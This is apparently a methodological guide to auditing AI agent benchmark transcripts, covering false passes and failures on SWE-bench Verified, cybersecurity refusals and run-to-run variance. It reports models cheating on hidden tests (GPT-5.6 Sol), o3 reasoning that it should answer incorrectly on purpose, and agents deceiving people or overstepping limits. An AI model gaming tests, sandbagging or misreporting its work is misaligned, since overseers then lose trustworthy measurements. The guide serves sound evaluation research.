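SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 projects. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of these projects, which account for 95 of the tasks. Two were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches, 265 that had passed the benchmark's unit tests and 31 that had failed. For each patch, they decided whether they would merge it (accept it into the project) or request changes, and they gave the main reason for any request.

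METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a patch came from a model or a person. It did tell them that the patches had passed automated tests, because the maintainers couldn't run their usual checks. If knowing that the patches had passed affected their reviews, it probably made them more lenient.

Maintainers sometimes disagree about good code, so METR also needed to know how often they would reject acceptable work. It gave them 47 human-written patches, drawn at random from those the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The grader's scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches passed the unit tests.

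The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the grader's pass rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. The two gaps together imply these averages:

grader's pass rate: about 57.6%

maintainers' acceptance rate: about 22.7%

adjusted acceptance rate: 22.7% / 0.68 ≈ 33.4%

The adjustment adds uncertainty that METR's error bars don't include. With only 47 human patches, the 95% interval for the maintainers' true acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%. The gap would be about 16 points if divided by 0.54 and about 29 if divided by 0.80. It is large in either case, but the sample is too small to justify a figure as precise as 24.2.

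Not all the rejected patches are false passes. Some failed to fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A working but clumsy fix is a true pass if the benchmark is supposed to test whether a model can fix bugs, but not if the evaluators want to know how much of a maintainer's work the model could take over. When METR loosened the standard to count any patch the maintainers thought was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points.

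The reasons for rejection also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the unit tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their core function. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. Recording only "false pass" would lose this information, so readers should also record the reason.

The gap also varied by project. After adjustment, it was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest and Sphinx had one maintainer each, so a strict reviewer would look the same as weak tests. Having two reviewers per project assess some of the same patches would help to separate these explanations.

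### What METR's study shows about failures

METR had maintainers review every usable passing patch but very few of the failing ones. For its main result, it assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the unit tests. To check this, it looked at the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 tasks, and found one task (3.7%) where the grader had rejected a valid patch.

One error in 27 is weak evidence of a low rate. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of finding at most one error would be

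(1 − *p*)²⁷ + 27*p*(1 − *p*)²⁶

This falls to 2.5% only when *p* reaches about 19%, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 19%. If *p* were 19%, the maintainers would have accepted about 8 more patches per 100 attempts. Adjustment raises that to 12, which would halve the 24-point gap.

Even this interval assumes that METR drew the failing patches at random, and METR acknowledges that they came from a pilot and a later check instead. METR also argues that people had screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid fixes, but OpenAI's audit later found many such tests. The study is good evidence about passes, but it leaves the rate of false failures almost unknown.

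METR is careful about what the gap means. The models had one try and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a review. Better prompting might fix many of the problems, so METR doesn't claim that the models lacked the ability to write acceptable patches. It also lists several practical limits:

- The study used part of one benchmark and one agent set-up (the software through which a model runs commands and edits files).
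- The bugs were old, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches.
- The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models might do better.

METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's. It treats this as weak evidence because the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were state of the art on release.

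### How false passes change a time horizon

False passes can distort a time horizon far more than they distort a pass rate. Using data from the same study, METR calculated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon as about 50 minutes with the unit tests and about 8 minutes with the maintainers' decisions. The exact figures are unstable because most of the tasks are similar in length, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

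*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the 2025 paper behind the method, describes three steps. Researchers record how long skilled people take to complete each task, measure how often the model succeeds, and fit a curve that relates the two. The horizon is the point where this curve crosses 50%. The curve is logistic, which means that the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) follow the formula

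odds = (*T*/*t*)^*b*

where *t* is the length of the task, *T* is the horizon and *b* shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose *b* is 1, so the odds halve each time the task length doubles. If a model passes 60% of eight-hour tasks, its odds are 1.5 and its horizon is 12 hours. If false passes raise its success rate to 80%, its odds are 4 and its horizon is 32 hours. Extra passes on long tasks can also flatten the curve. If that lowers *b* to 0.5, the horizon becomes 8 × 4² = 128 hours, more than ten times the original 12.

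Long tasks are also scarce. METR expanded its set to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). A few wrong verdicts on these can therefore change the estimate substantially.

This happened in June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

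| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so it wasn't a neutral compromise. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't significantly ahead of its rivals.

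METR's *Progress Report* (2026) on its wider assessment of AI agents also describes cheating in apparently successful attempts at long tasks, so the problem wasn't confined to one model. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Passes on the longest tasks therefore deserve their own stratum, which is usually small enough for evaluators to read in full.

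### Whether an unintended solution should count as a pass

In the *Background* to its search, CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or understood that it was doing anything wrong. For example, CAISI's instructions for Cybench hadn't told models not to look up walkthroughs. CAISI still counted solutions that relied on them as cheating, because finding a walkthrough shows little about whether a model can break into a system. It adds that counting such solutions as passes can be unfair to models that keep to the spirit of the instructions.

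This approach depends on evaluators knowing what they intended. CAISI told models on CVE-Bench not to look up "any additional information" about the vulnerability, but later decided to let them download the program's source code, since human researchers often do. A reader who enforced the original wording would have marked good work as cheating and understated the models' ability. CAISI rewrote the rule. Readers of other evaluations will also need a list of permitted help, such as software documentation, before they start.

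A model that clearly cheated on a task might still have been able to solve it properly, so changing its pass to a failure may create a false failure. The corrected score measures how often the model solved tasks in the intended way, which can be lower than how often it could have done so. To measure ability, evaluators have to close the loophole and run the task again. They should replace every model's attempts at that task, because rerunning only the cheating attempts would give the models that cheated an extra chance.

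When evaluators can't rerun a task, how they count passes by cheating can change the score considerably. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 40 proper passes, 10 passes by cheating and 50 failures. Its pass rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 50% if it counts as success. If the evaluators discard the cheating attempts, the rate is 40/90, or about 44%. Discarding them assumes that, without cheating, the model would have solved those ten tasks about as often as the others. This is probably too generous if models cheat mainly when a task is too hard for them.

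CAISI suggests that evaluators can discard cheating attempts when they are rare, and have the scoring fail them automatically when they are common. Counting them as failures seems the better default in both cases, because it keeps hard tasks in the data. But in an evaluation of dangerous abilities, this is less cautious because it makes the model look less capable. Evaluators should then also publish the score with cheating counted as success, and say whether it would change their verdict.

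## Reading attempts that failed

False failures have more possible causes than false passes, because a fault in the tools, the instructions, the grader or the model is usually enough to make an attempt fail.

Kirgis and colleagues collected examples from published evaluations. On some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and adding missing tools often improved performance by more than 10%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader allowed too narrow a range of numerical answers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%. Of the 25 faulty tasks in their own review of the airline benchmark, nine had an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

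### An order for the checks

| Check | Signs in the transcript | How to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the environment work? | "Command not found", "permission denied", a missing file, a server that never replies | Run the reference solution in the same environment |
| 2. Were the instructions clear and complete? | The model made a reasonable choice that the grader didn't allow for | Ask someone who hasn't seen the tests what the task requires |
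| 3. Did the grader judge the work correctly? | Finished work that fails because of a name, a format or an extra feature | Compare each failed test with the instructions |
| 4. Did the model try? | Refusals, policy warnings, long messages without tool calls | Look for the same pattern in other attempts, then rerun with a different prompt |
| 5. Did the model hit a limit? | The transcript stops at a token, time or message limit while the model is still making progress | Rerun some attempts with a higher limit |
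| 6. If none of this explains the failure, what did the model get wrong? | A bug, a false assumption or a hopeless approach | Find the step where the model left the route of the reference solution |

Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to deal with problems in the environment before asking questions about the model, because these problems can distort the measurement. Suppose the testing machine lacks a package for reading compressed files. The model uses most of its budget of tokens (word fragments) writing a replacement, then runs out. A reader who starts from the end of the transcript will blame the token limit or decide that the model works inefficiently, whereas checking the environment first will reveal the missing package.

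A failure can be true even when the transcript contains an error message. The model may have mistyped the command, or it may have installed the missing tool a minute later and failed for another reason. A useful test is whether the fault would also have stopped a capable person with the same tools. Some of the tool errors that Kirgis and colleagues mention were probably the models' own mistakes, so those failures would be true.

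Running the reference solution is an easy way to find a broken environment, but it is a much weaker check on the grader. Tests normally accept the solution the test writer had in mind, but they may reject a different solution that is just as good, so the third check needs a person to compare the tests with the instructions.

The kind of fault also determines the repair. If only the grader was wrong, and the model never saw the grader's output, evaluators can fix the grader and regrade the stored work. If the environment was broken, they have to run the task again, because the model would have acted differently in a working environment.

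Failures that hit a limit are harder to classify. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that models keep solving more cybersecurity tasks as their token budget grows, even over several orders of magnitude. An attempt that stops at 2.5 million tokens is a true failure if the evaluators wanted to know what the model can do with that budget, but it doesn't show whether the model could solve the task with a larger one.

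### UK AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts

UK AISI found several of these problems in one evaluation. The evaluation used private cybersecurity tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, in which the model had to find a secret string called a flag. The nine models were released publicly between February 2024 and May 2025 by two anonymised developers, labelled A and B.

Each model had a Python tool, a command line, two tools for analysing compiled programs and a tool for submitting the flag, with no limit on guesses. An attempt ended when the model found the flag, used 2.5 million tokens or filled its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Whenever the model wrote a message without using a tool, the software prompted it to continue.

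The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. After reading their first selection of failures, the researchers measured the length and composition of all the transcripts and searched for particular problems with keywords and with a language model.

The clearest problem was outright refusal, which UK AISI calls hard refusal. Model B4's refusals, mentioned earlier, also showed up in the keyword search, where 30% of its transcripts contained "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The same sentence appeared in 10% of the transcripts of B5, the same developer's newest model, and 31% of B5's transcripts contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.

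B4 usually sent its refusals through the tool for submitting flags. It used this tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, roughly 85 times per attempt. As a result, nearly every message B4 sent used a tool, as its instructions required. An evaluator who checked only whether the model was using its tools would have seen no problem.

Other models started the task but later stopped working on it and declared it impossible, asked for help or told the user what to do next. UK AISI calls this an eventual soft refusal. In a scan of ten unsolved tasks, such statements appeared in 20% to 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3, but in almost none from the two newest models, A4 and B5.

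The same scan also found hardly any hard refusals by B5, although the keyword search had found them in a tenth of B5's transcripts. The sample size is one possible reason. If a problem affects one attempt in ten, a random sample of ten attempts will miss it about 35% of the time.

Models that gave up early also wrote longer messages. The median message from A1, B2 and B3 was nearly 1,000 characters, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. On tasks that no model solved, these three models' long messages became more common as an attempt went on and coincided with gaps in tool use. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a short summary of the study, adds that two of the agents used a tool in fewer than half of their messages.

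One of A1's farewell messages, which begins "My dearest friend", gives a lack of access to the program files as the reason for the failure. A reader can't tell from the message whether the files were missing by mistake, which would make the failure false, or withheld on purpose, as in some of UK AISI's tasks. The reader has to return to the first check and find out what the environment should have contained.

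### When a refusal is a false failure

Whether a refusal is a false failure depends on what the evaluators wanted to measure. Refusing to attack a computer system may be the right result in a test of safeguards, but in a test of dangerous abilities it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. That matters because somebody might later find a prompt that the model doesn't refuse. UK AISI was measuring ability, so B4's refusals were false failures even if B4 couldn't have solved the tasks.

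It is less clear how to count attempts in which the model gave up. Persistence is arguably part of the ability to do long tasks, and a model that stops halfway is less useful. But UK AISI suggests that changes to the prompts might have made the models use their tools more often. If a slightly different "continue" message would have kept a model working, the failure reflects the set-up more than the model. Readers should give these attempts their own label, and evaluators can rerun some of them with a better prompt before deciding how to count them.

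The effect of refusals on a score depends on how they are spread across tasks. Suppose a model would solve any given task on 20% of its attempts if it always tried. With ten attempts, it would solve about 89% of the tasks at least once:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Now suppose that it refuses 30% of the time. If it refuses three of the ten attempts at every task, it has seven real tries at each and solves about 79%:

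1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.79

If it instead refuses every attempt at 30% of the tasks, it solves only about 62%:

0.7 × 0.89 ≈ 0.62

Evaluators should count refusals by task as well as overall, because a task provides some evidence about the model's ability unless the model refused every attempt at it.

UK AISI didn't rerun the attempts with these problems fixed, so it couldn't measure how many more tasks the models would have solved. It also found that two of developer A's models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to "high". A reader could easily miss this in a single transcript, because nothing visibly goes wrong.

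A model can also fail on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues quote a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasons that scoring very well on physics questions would lead to a penalty, and that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly". Without the reasoning, such an answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

### METR's scoring errors

Reading the model's messages may not be enough to find an error in the scoring code. Kirgis and colleagues, citing a 2025 post by METR, report that a scoring bug in METR's HCAST collection of tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

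METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of its estimates, doesn't discuss this bug, but it lists the earlier estimate of Sonnet 4.5's time horizon as 122 minutes, with a 95% interval from 59 to 252 minutes. If the 16% refers to the time horizon, the error was about 20 minutes, which is small compared with the statistical uncertainty. But more attempts would reduce that uncertainty without changing the bug's effect. Such a bug can also distort comparisons between models if it affects some more than others.

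For the revision, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, nearly a third of the set in total. It did so mostly because descriptions were confusing, tasks were easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. Only some of these faults would have caused false failures, but their number suggests that even experienced evaluators should expect faults in their tasks.

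METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff try each new model on a small set of tasks and adjust the set-up to remove spurious failures. They then run six attempts at each task in the main set, restart attempts when the infrastructure breaks, and check that the model had enough tokens. Several people also review attempts that look like cheating. A scoring bug could still get past these checks, because the attempt would run normally, stay within its token budget and look like any other failure. To catch the bug, someone would have to compare the submitted work with the score.

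### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI made that kind of comparison on a large scale for SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark that METR's maintainers reviewed. Each task gives a model a description of a bug and the code from before a human developer fixed it. The model isn't given the tests, some of which check that the bug is gone and others that the rest of the program still works.

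The benchmark was already an attempt to remove false failures. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. By early 2026, progress was slow, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

In the audit described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, for a total of at least 828 reviews. When an engineer reported a problem, another team checked it.

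The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. OpenAI reports the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require one particular way of fixing the bug | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests too wide: they check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
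| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The task is to produce diagrams that take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description. If a model solves the problem without creating a function of that name, the tests will crash.

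OpenAI's example of tests that are too wide comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The human developer had fixed three problems with one function in a single change. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed because of the other two.

Both faults come from using a human developer's tests for a purpose they weren't meant for. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that these tests can be too strict because the developer wrote them to check a particular change and had no reason to allow for every other good solution.

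### Why 59.4% is not the benchmark's flaw rate

OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one of the main reasons a strong model would keep failing a task. The audited tasks were therefore more likely to have faulty tests than the rest of SWE-bench Verified, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and this is a minimum, because nobody audited the other 362. If 10% of those were faulty too, the total would be about 118, or 23.6%. o3 consistently solved the unaudited tasks, so few of them can have tests that reject every reasonable solution. But their tests might reject a valid but unusual solution that o3 never tried, or accept an incorrect one.

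Even the minimum is higher than the estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that 5% to 10% of tasks are flawed. One of its reasons was that the benchmark only includes problems with a human fix that the project had accepted. An accepted fix is good evidence that a solution exists, but it doesn't show that other solutions would pass the tests.

If no model could properly solve the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, less than three points above the record of 80.9%. The true limit is less exact, because OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model can pass some of them if its training data included the original fix. That may be how GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

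### Comparing OpenAI's audit with METR's study

On the same benchmark, METR found one false failure in 27 tasks (3.7%). OpenAI's figure is 16 times as high. Both figures can be right, for three reasons.

The most important difference between the OpenAI and METR reviews is how they chose what to review. OpenAI took the tasks that were hardest for o3 from the whole benchmark. The few failing patches that METR reviewed weren't a random sample, and none came from pylint or SymPy.

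They also counted different things. OpenAI asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether they had rejected this particular one. A model can submit a bad patch to a task with bad tests. If the task was still possible, that is a true failure, and METR would find no error where OpenAI would find a faulty task. (The 15.3% that Dong and colleagues found for computer-use benchmarks is a share of failed attempts, so it is closer to METR's figure in kind.)

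Finally, METR's standard was stricter than OpenAI's. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers could reject a PR (pull request, a proposed code change) for messy code even if it fixed the bug. OpenAI's standard is whether the code works, so a failing grade for such a change would be a false failure by that standard but not by METR's.

A rough calculation shows how much these differences can matter. Suppose a model attempts each of the 500 tasks once and fails 200 of them, which is roughly the average failure rate in METR's study. If 80 of these failures are on faulty tasks, and half of the patches for those tasks do fix the bug, then 40 of the 200 failures, or 20%, are working patches that the tests rejected.

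In METR's study, maintainers accepted about 40% of the patches that had passed the tests. If they accepted the same share of these 40 working patches, they would accept 16, or 8% of the failures. In a random sample of 27 failures, the chance of finding at most one such patch would be

0.92²⁷ + 27 × 0.08 × 0.92²⁶ ≈ 0.35

So METR could easily have found one or none, even if the benchmark had all the faults OpenAI reported. The assumption that half the patches work is a guess. Measuring the real share would require drawing failed patches at random from the whole benchmark and judging separately whether each one works and whether a maintainer would accept it.

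### How the choice of stratum affects the corrected score

METR mostly read passes and concluded that the benchmark can make models look more useful than they are. OpenAI audited tasks with many failures and found that the tests can make models look less able than they are. Each found the kind of error that occurs in the results it examined. Auditing passes can only lower a score, because the only possible correction is from pass to failure, and auditing failures can only raise it for the same reason in reverse.

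In the earlier example with 300 passes and 700 failures, the recorded pass rate is 30%, but 60 of the passes and 35 of the failures are scored wrongly. Evaluators who read only the passes and corrected every error would report 24%, while those who did the same with only the failures would report 33.5%. Correcting both kinds of error gives the true rate of 27.5%.

Choosing which attempts to read gives evaluators some room to get the result they want. A developer who wants a higher score can honestly report every false failure and not look for false passes. Someone who thinks models are overrated can do the opposite. Readers of an audit should therefore check which attempts the auditors read before accepting a corrected score.

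A transcript from one group sometimes reveals an error in the other. If a model passed only by writing its own replacement for a missing package, the same missing package may have caused false failures in other attempts. A failed attempt to exploit the grader may point to a loophole that another attempt used successfully. Readers who find evidence like this should check every attempt at the task.

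Whether evaluators should read more failures or more passes can depend on the purpose of the evaluation. If they want to rule out a dangerous ability, they should read more failures, because a false failure could lead them to declare an unsafe model safe. A false pass is the greater risk when they want to show that a model can do useful work, so they should then read more passes.

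## Reading tasks where repeated attempts disagree

When a model attempts the same task several times, it often passes some attempts and fails others. These mixed tasks deserve their own stratum because a pass and a failure are much easier to compare when they come from the same task than from different tasks.

Mixed results are common. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in GAIA, which involves web browsing and work with files, and in a cleaned version of τ-Bench Airline. Consistency was low for every model and had improved little in two years, although accuracy had risen substantially. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of aircraft emergency procedures, 12 models attempted 73 tasks three times each, and 30.6% of the 876 model-task pairs had mixed results.

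Stronger models are sometimes much more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested models on diagnosing the root causes of faults. One model had mixed results on 32% to 36% of cases, and a stronger one on 7% to 8%. But Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their attempts vary more.

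A steady overall score can hide much of this disagreement. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports scores of 88% and 91% on two runs of the same 100 tasks. Between the runs, nine tasks changed from fail to pass and six from pass to fail.

### Finding the source of the disagreement

One source of disagreement is the model itself, which chooses each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change which token that is. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web development tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero.

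*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) draws on 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, ten per task in each of 12 configurations. The score from a single run through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation, and it lowered one model's average pass rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. Evaluators who choose temperature zero to get more consistent results may therefore be measuring a less capable system.

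Other sources have nothing to do with how the model picks its tokens, and each has its own test:

| Possible source | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent grader | Grade the same stored output several times | The verdict changes |
| Unstable environment | Replay one attempt's commands, without the model, in several fresh copies of the environment | The output of the commands changes |
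| Unclear instructions | Spell out what the grader requires and rerun the task | Failures become rarer |
| Lucky guessing | Rerun the task with more answer options, or with new values that change the answer | The pass rate falls towards the new chance level |
| Randomness in the model | Rerun the task with the environment and grader fixed | Results still vary |

Regrading is the best place to start because it needs no new attempts. A language model judge may grade the same answer differently from one run to the next, and so may unit tests that depend on the time or a network connection.

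Evaluators should also separate crashes from ordinary failures. *ARIA* (2026) describes a system that tests car infotainment software and reports five runs of each of six scenarios. Most of the disagreement came from runs that hit a step limit or ran out of retries before reaching a verdict. When runs of the same scenario did reach a verdict, they agreed.

Fixing the environment can show how much of the variation comes from the model. *ContractBench* (2026) used a simulated clock, fixed random seeds and a deterministic grader. Results still varied, but eight tasks accounted for most of the variation and the other 25 hardly varied. Many of the eight had tight deadlines, so a slightly different order of actions could decide the result.

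Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested several sources separately on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. They measured the share of tasks that a model solved in all three attempts:

- Removing randomness from token choice raised this share for two models (from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%) but lowered it for a third, from 22.2% to 16.6%.
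- Cosmetic changes to the environment lowered it from 61.2% to 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made almost no difference for Kimi 2.5.
- Clearer instructions raised it from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi.

The clearer instructions also raised GPT-5's average pass rate, from 57.6% to 68.1%. The researchers had consulted the grading script when writing the instructions, so the models learned from them what the script checked for. This suggests that some of GPT-5's earlier failures were false failures, in which the model had interpreted a vague request reasonably.

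Lucky guesses matter most when a task has few possible answers. A model that guesses among four options passes 25% of the time, so its repeated attempts will probably disagree. With ten options, its pass rate would fall to 10%, whereas a model that knew the answer would keep passing. In the transcript, a lucky guess looks like a correct answer with no working that leads to it.

### Within-task variance

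If a model passes a task with probability *p*, the within-task variance of its results is

*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25 − (*p* − 0.5)²

The second form shows why the variance peaks at *p* = 0.5, where it is 0.25. The variance falls to 0.09 when the model passes 90% of the time, and to zero when it always passes or always fails. The chance that two attempts disagree is twice the variance, which is 50% at *p* = 0.5 and 18% at *p* = 0.9.

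Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as (2*p* − 1)², or 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's pass rate on a task. The score runs from 0 for a task that the model passes half the time to 1 for a task with the same result every time. A model that always fails a task is therefore perfectly consistent, so a wrong answer key needn't cause any disagreement. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks from τ-Bench Airline, accuracy improved significantly but consistency didn't reliably improve. Wrong answer keys are more likely to turn up among tasks with no successes than among tasks with mixed results.

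For tasks with partial credit, evaluators can use the variance of the scores themselves. One model in *SaaS-Bench* (2026) earned 19 of 28 points in one attempt at an expenses task and none in another attempt at the same task.

### Choosing mixed tasks from a few attempts

Evaluators don't know *p* and have to estimate it, often from three to five attempts. The chance that *k* attempts include at least one pass and one failure is

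1 − *p*^*k* − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| True pass rate | Looks mixed after 3 attempts | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 63% | 83% | 97% |
| 90% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 98% | 6% | 10% | 18% |

Three attempts at a task that the model solves 90% of the time will disagree 27% of the time. Five attempts at a task that it solves half the time will still all agree about 6% of the time.

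Suppose a benchmark has 80 tasks that a model solves 90% of the time and 20 that it solves half the time. After three attempts at each, about 22 of the first group and 15 of the second will show both successes and failures. About 60% of these mixed tasks are therefore ones the model nearly always solves. Making more attempts doesn't help if a single disagreement is enough to select a task, because the model occasionally fails even the tasks it usually solves. Ranking tasks by their estimated variance is better.

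The simplest estimate of the variance replaces *p* with the observed pass rate, but this is a problem when tasks have different numbers of attempts. A task with one pass in two attempts gets the maximum variance of 0.25, so it ranks above a task with three passes in ten, which gets 0.21, even though two attempts are very little evidence.

A hierarchical model deals with this by pooling information across tasks. It assumes that the pass rates of all tasks come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from the whole benchmark, and then updates it with each task's own results. A common choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. They act like *a* extra passes and *b* extra failures added to every task. After *c* passes in *n* attempts, the expected within-task variance is

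(*c* + *a*)(*n* − *c* + *b*) / ((*n* + *a* + *b*)(*n* + *a* + *b* + 1))

The values of *a* and *b* depend on how strongly results cluster by task. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this clustering in 147,002 attempts at software tasks. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where 0 means the task makes no difference and 1 means all attempts at a task have the same result. In the beta model, this measure equals 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). If it is 0.75 and half of all attempts pass, *a* and *b* are both 1/6.

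The task with one pass in two attempts then has an expected variance of 0.175, and the task with three passes in ten has 0.194, which reverses their order. A task with three passes in three attempts gets 0.037 instead of zero because it might still fail next time.

Corani, Benavoli and colleagues used the same idea to compare classifiers across many datasets in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016). Analysing the datasets together gave a smaller estimation error than averaging the results for each one separately. However, pooling pulls the estimates for unusual tasks towards the rest, so evaluators should fit the model separately for very different kinds of task.

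Evaluators can also make more attempts where the ranking is uncertain. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding attempts until the uncertainty interval is narrow enough, which can take many attempts. At a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points after 20 attempts and still 6 after 64, the number OpenAI used to select tasks for its audit. Evaluators should estimate a selected task's pass rate from the new attempts alone, because the task may have been selected due to chance results in the first few.

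### Comparing a pass with a failure

A matched pair is one pass and one failure by the same model on the same task with the same set-up. Two unrelated transcripts may differ because one task was harder or one model was better, and these differences can even reverse a pattern.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found such a reversal in 9,374 attempts by 19 coding agents (models with the software that runs them). For every agent, failed attempts were longer on average than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful attempts were longer, at 44.0 steps against 39.6. Failures were longer overall because agents take more steps on hard tasks and fail them more often. The second comparison holds the task constant but not the agent, as a matched pair would, because each agent made only one attempt per task.

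Comparing repeated attempts can also show whether a failure reflects a lack of knowledge. When a model in *AeroCopilotBench* failed after leaving out a required step, the researchers checked its other two attempts at the same task. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the omitted steps appeared in at least one of those attempts. In those cases, the model could evidently take the step but didn't do so reliably.

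Before comparing the transcripts, readers should check both grades, because the passing attempt may not have deserved its pass or the two attempts may have submitted equivalent work. They then look for the point where the attempts diverged in substance, which is rarely the first difference in the text. In one configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues studied, the text of the attempts typically diverged within the first five tokens, usually long before the model had taken any action.

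*SWE-Trail* (2026) uses a language model to look for the earliest lasting difference between attempts that affected the outcome. The instructions exclude differences in wording and harmless changes in order. A relevant difference changes something like the evaluated model's hypothesis, the code it edits, how it tests its work or when it stops. If the attempts never reached comparable states, the language model must record that. In a second stage, it assesses each attempt's steps up to the difference without seeing the outcome or any later steps.

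*RMSWeb* (2026), which covers models that use websites, instead searches backwards for the last point where both attempts were in a similar position, such as on the same page with similar progress, but took different actions. This point is often more useful to a human reader than the first difference. If the failing attempt took a wrong turn and later returned to the same position as the successful one, the wrong turn probably didn't decide the result, unless it used up too much time or too many tokens.

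*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, August 2026) tested how code agents perform when a program's code is rewritten without changing what it does. From 17,280 attempts, the researchers chose 20 transcripts to read closely. They picked 12 by hand, three for high variance and the rest for reasons such as a large drop in pass rate or a rise in cost. The other eight came from a language model's screening of 115 failures.

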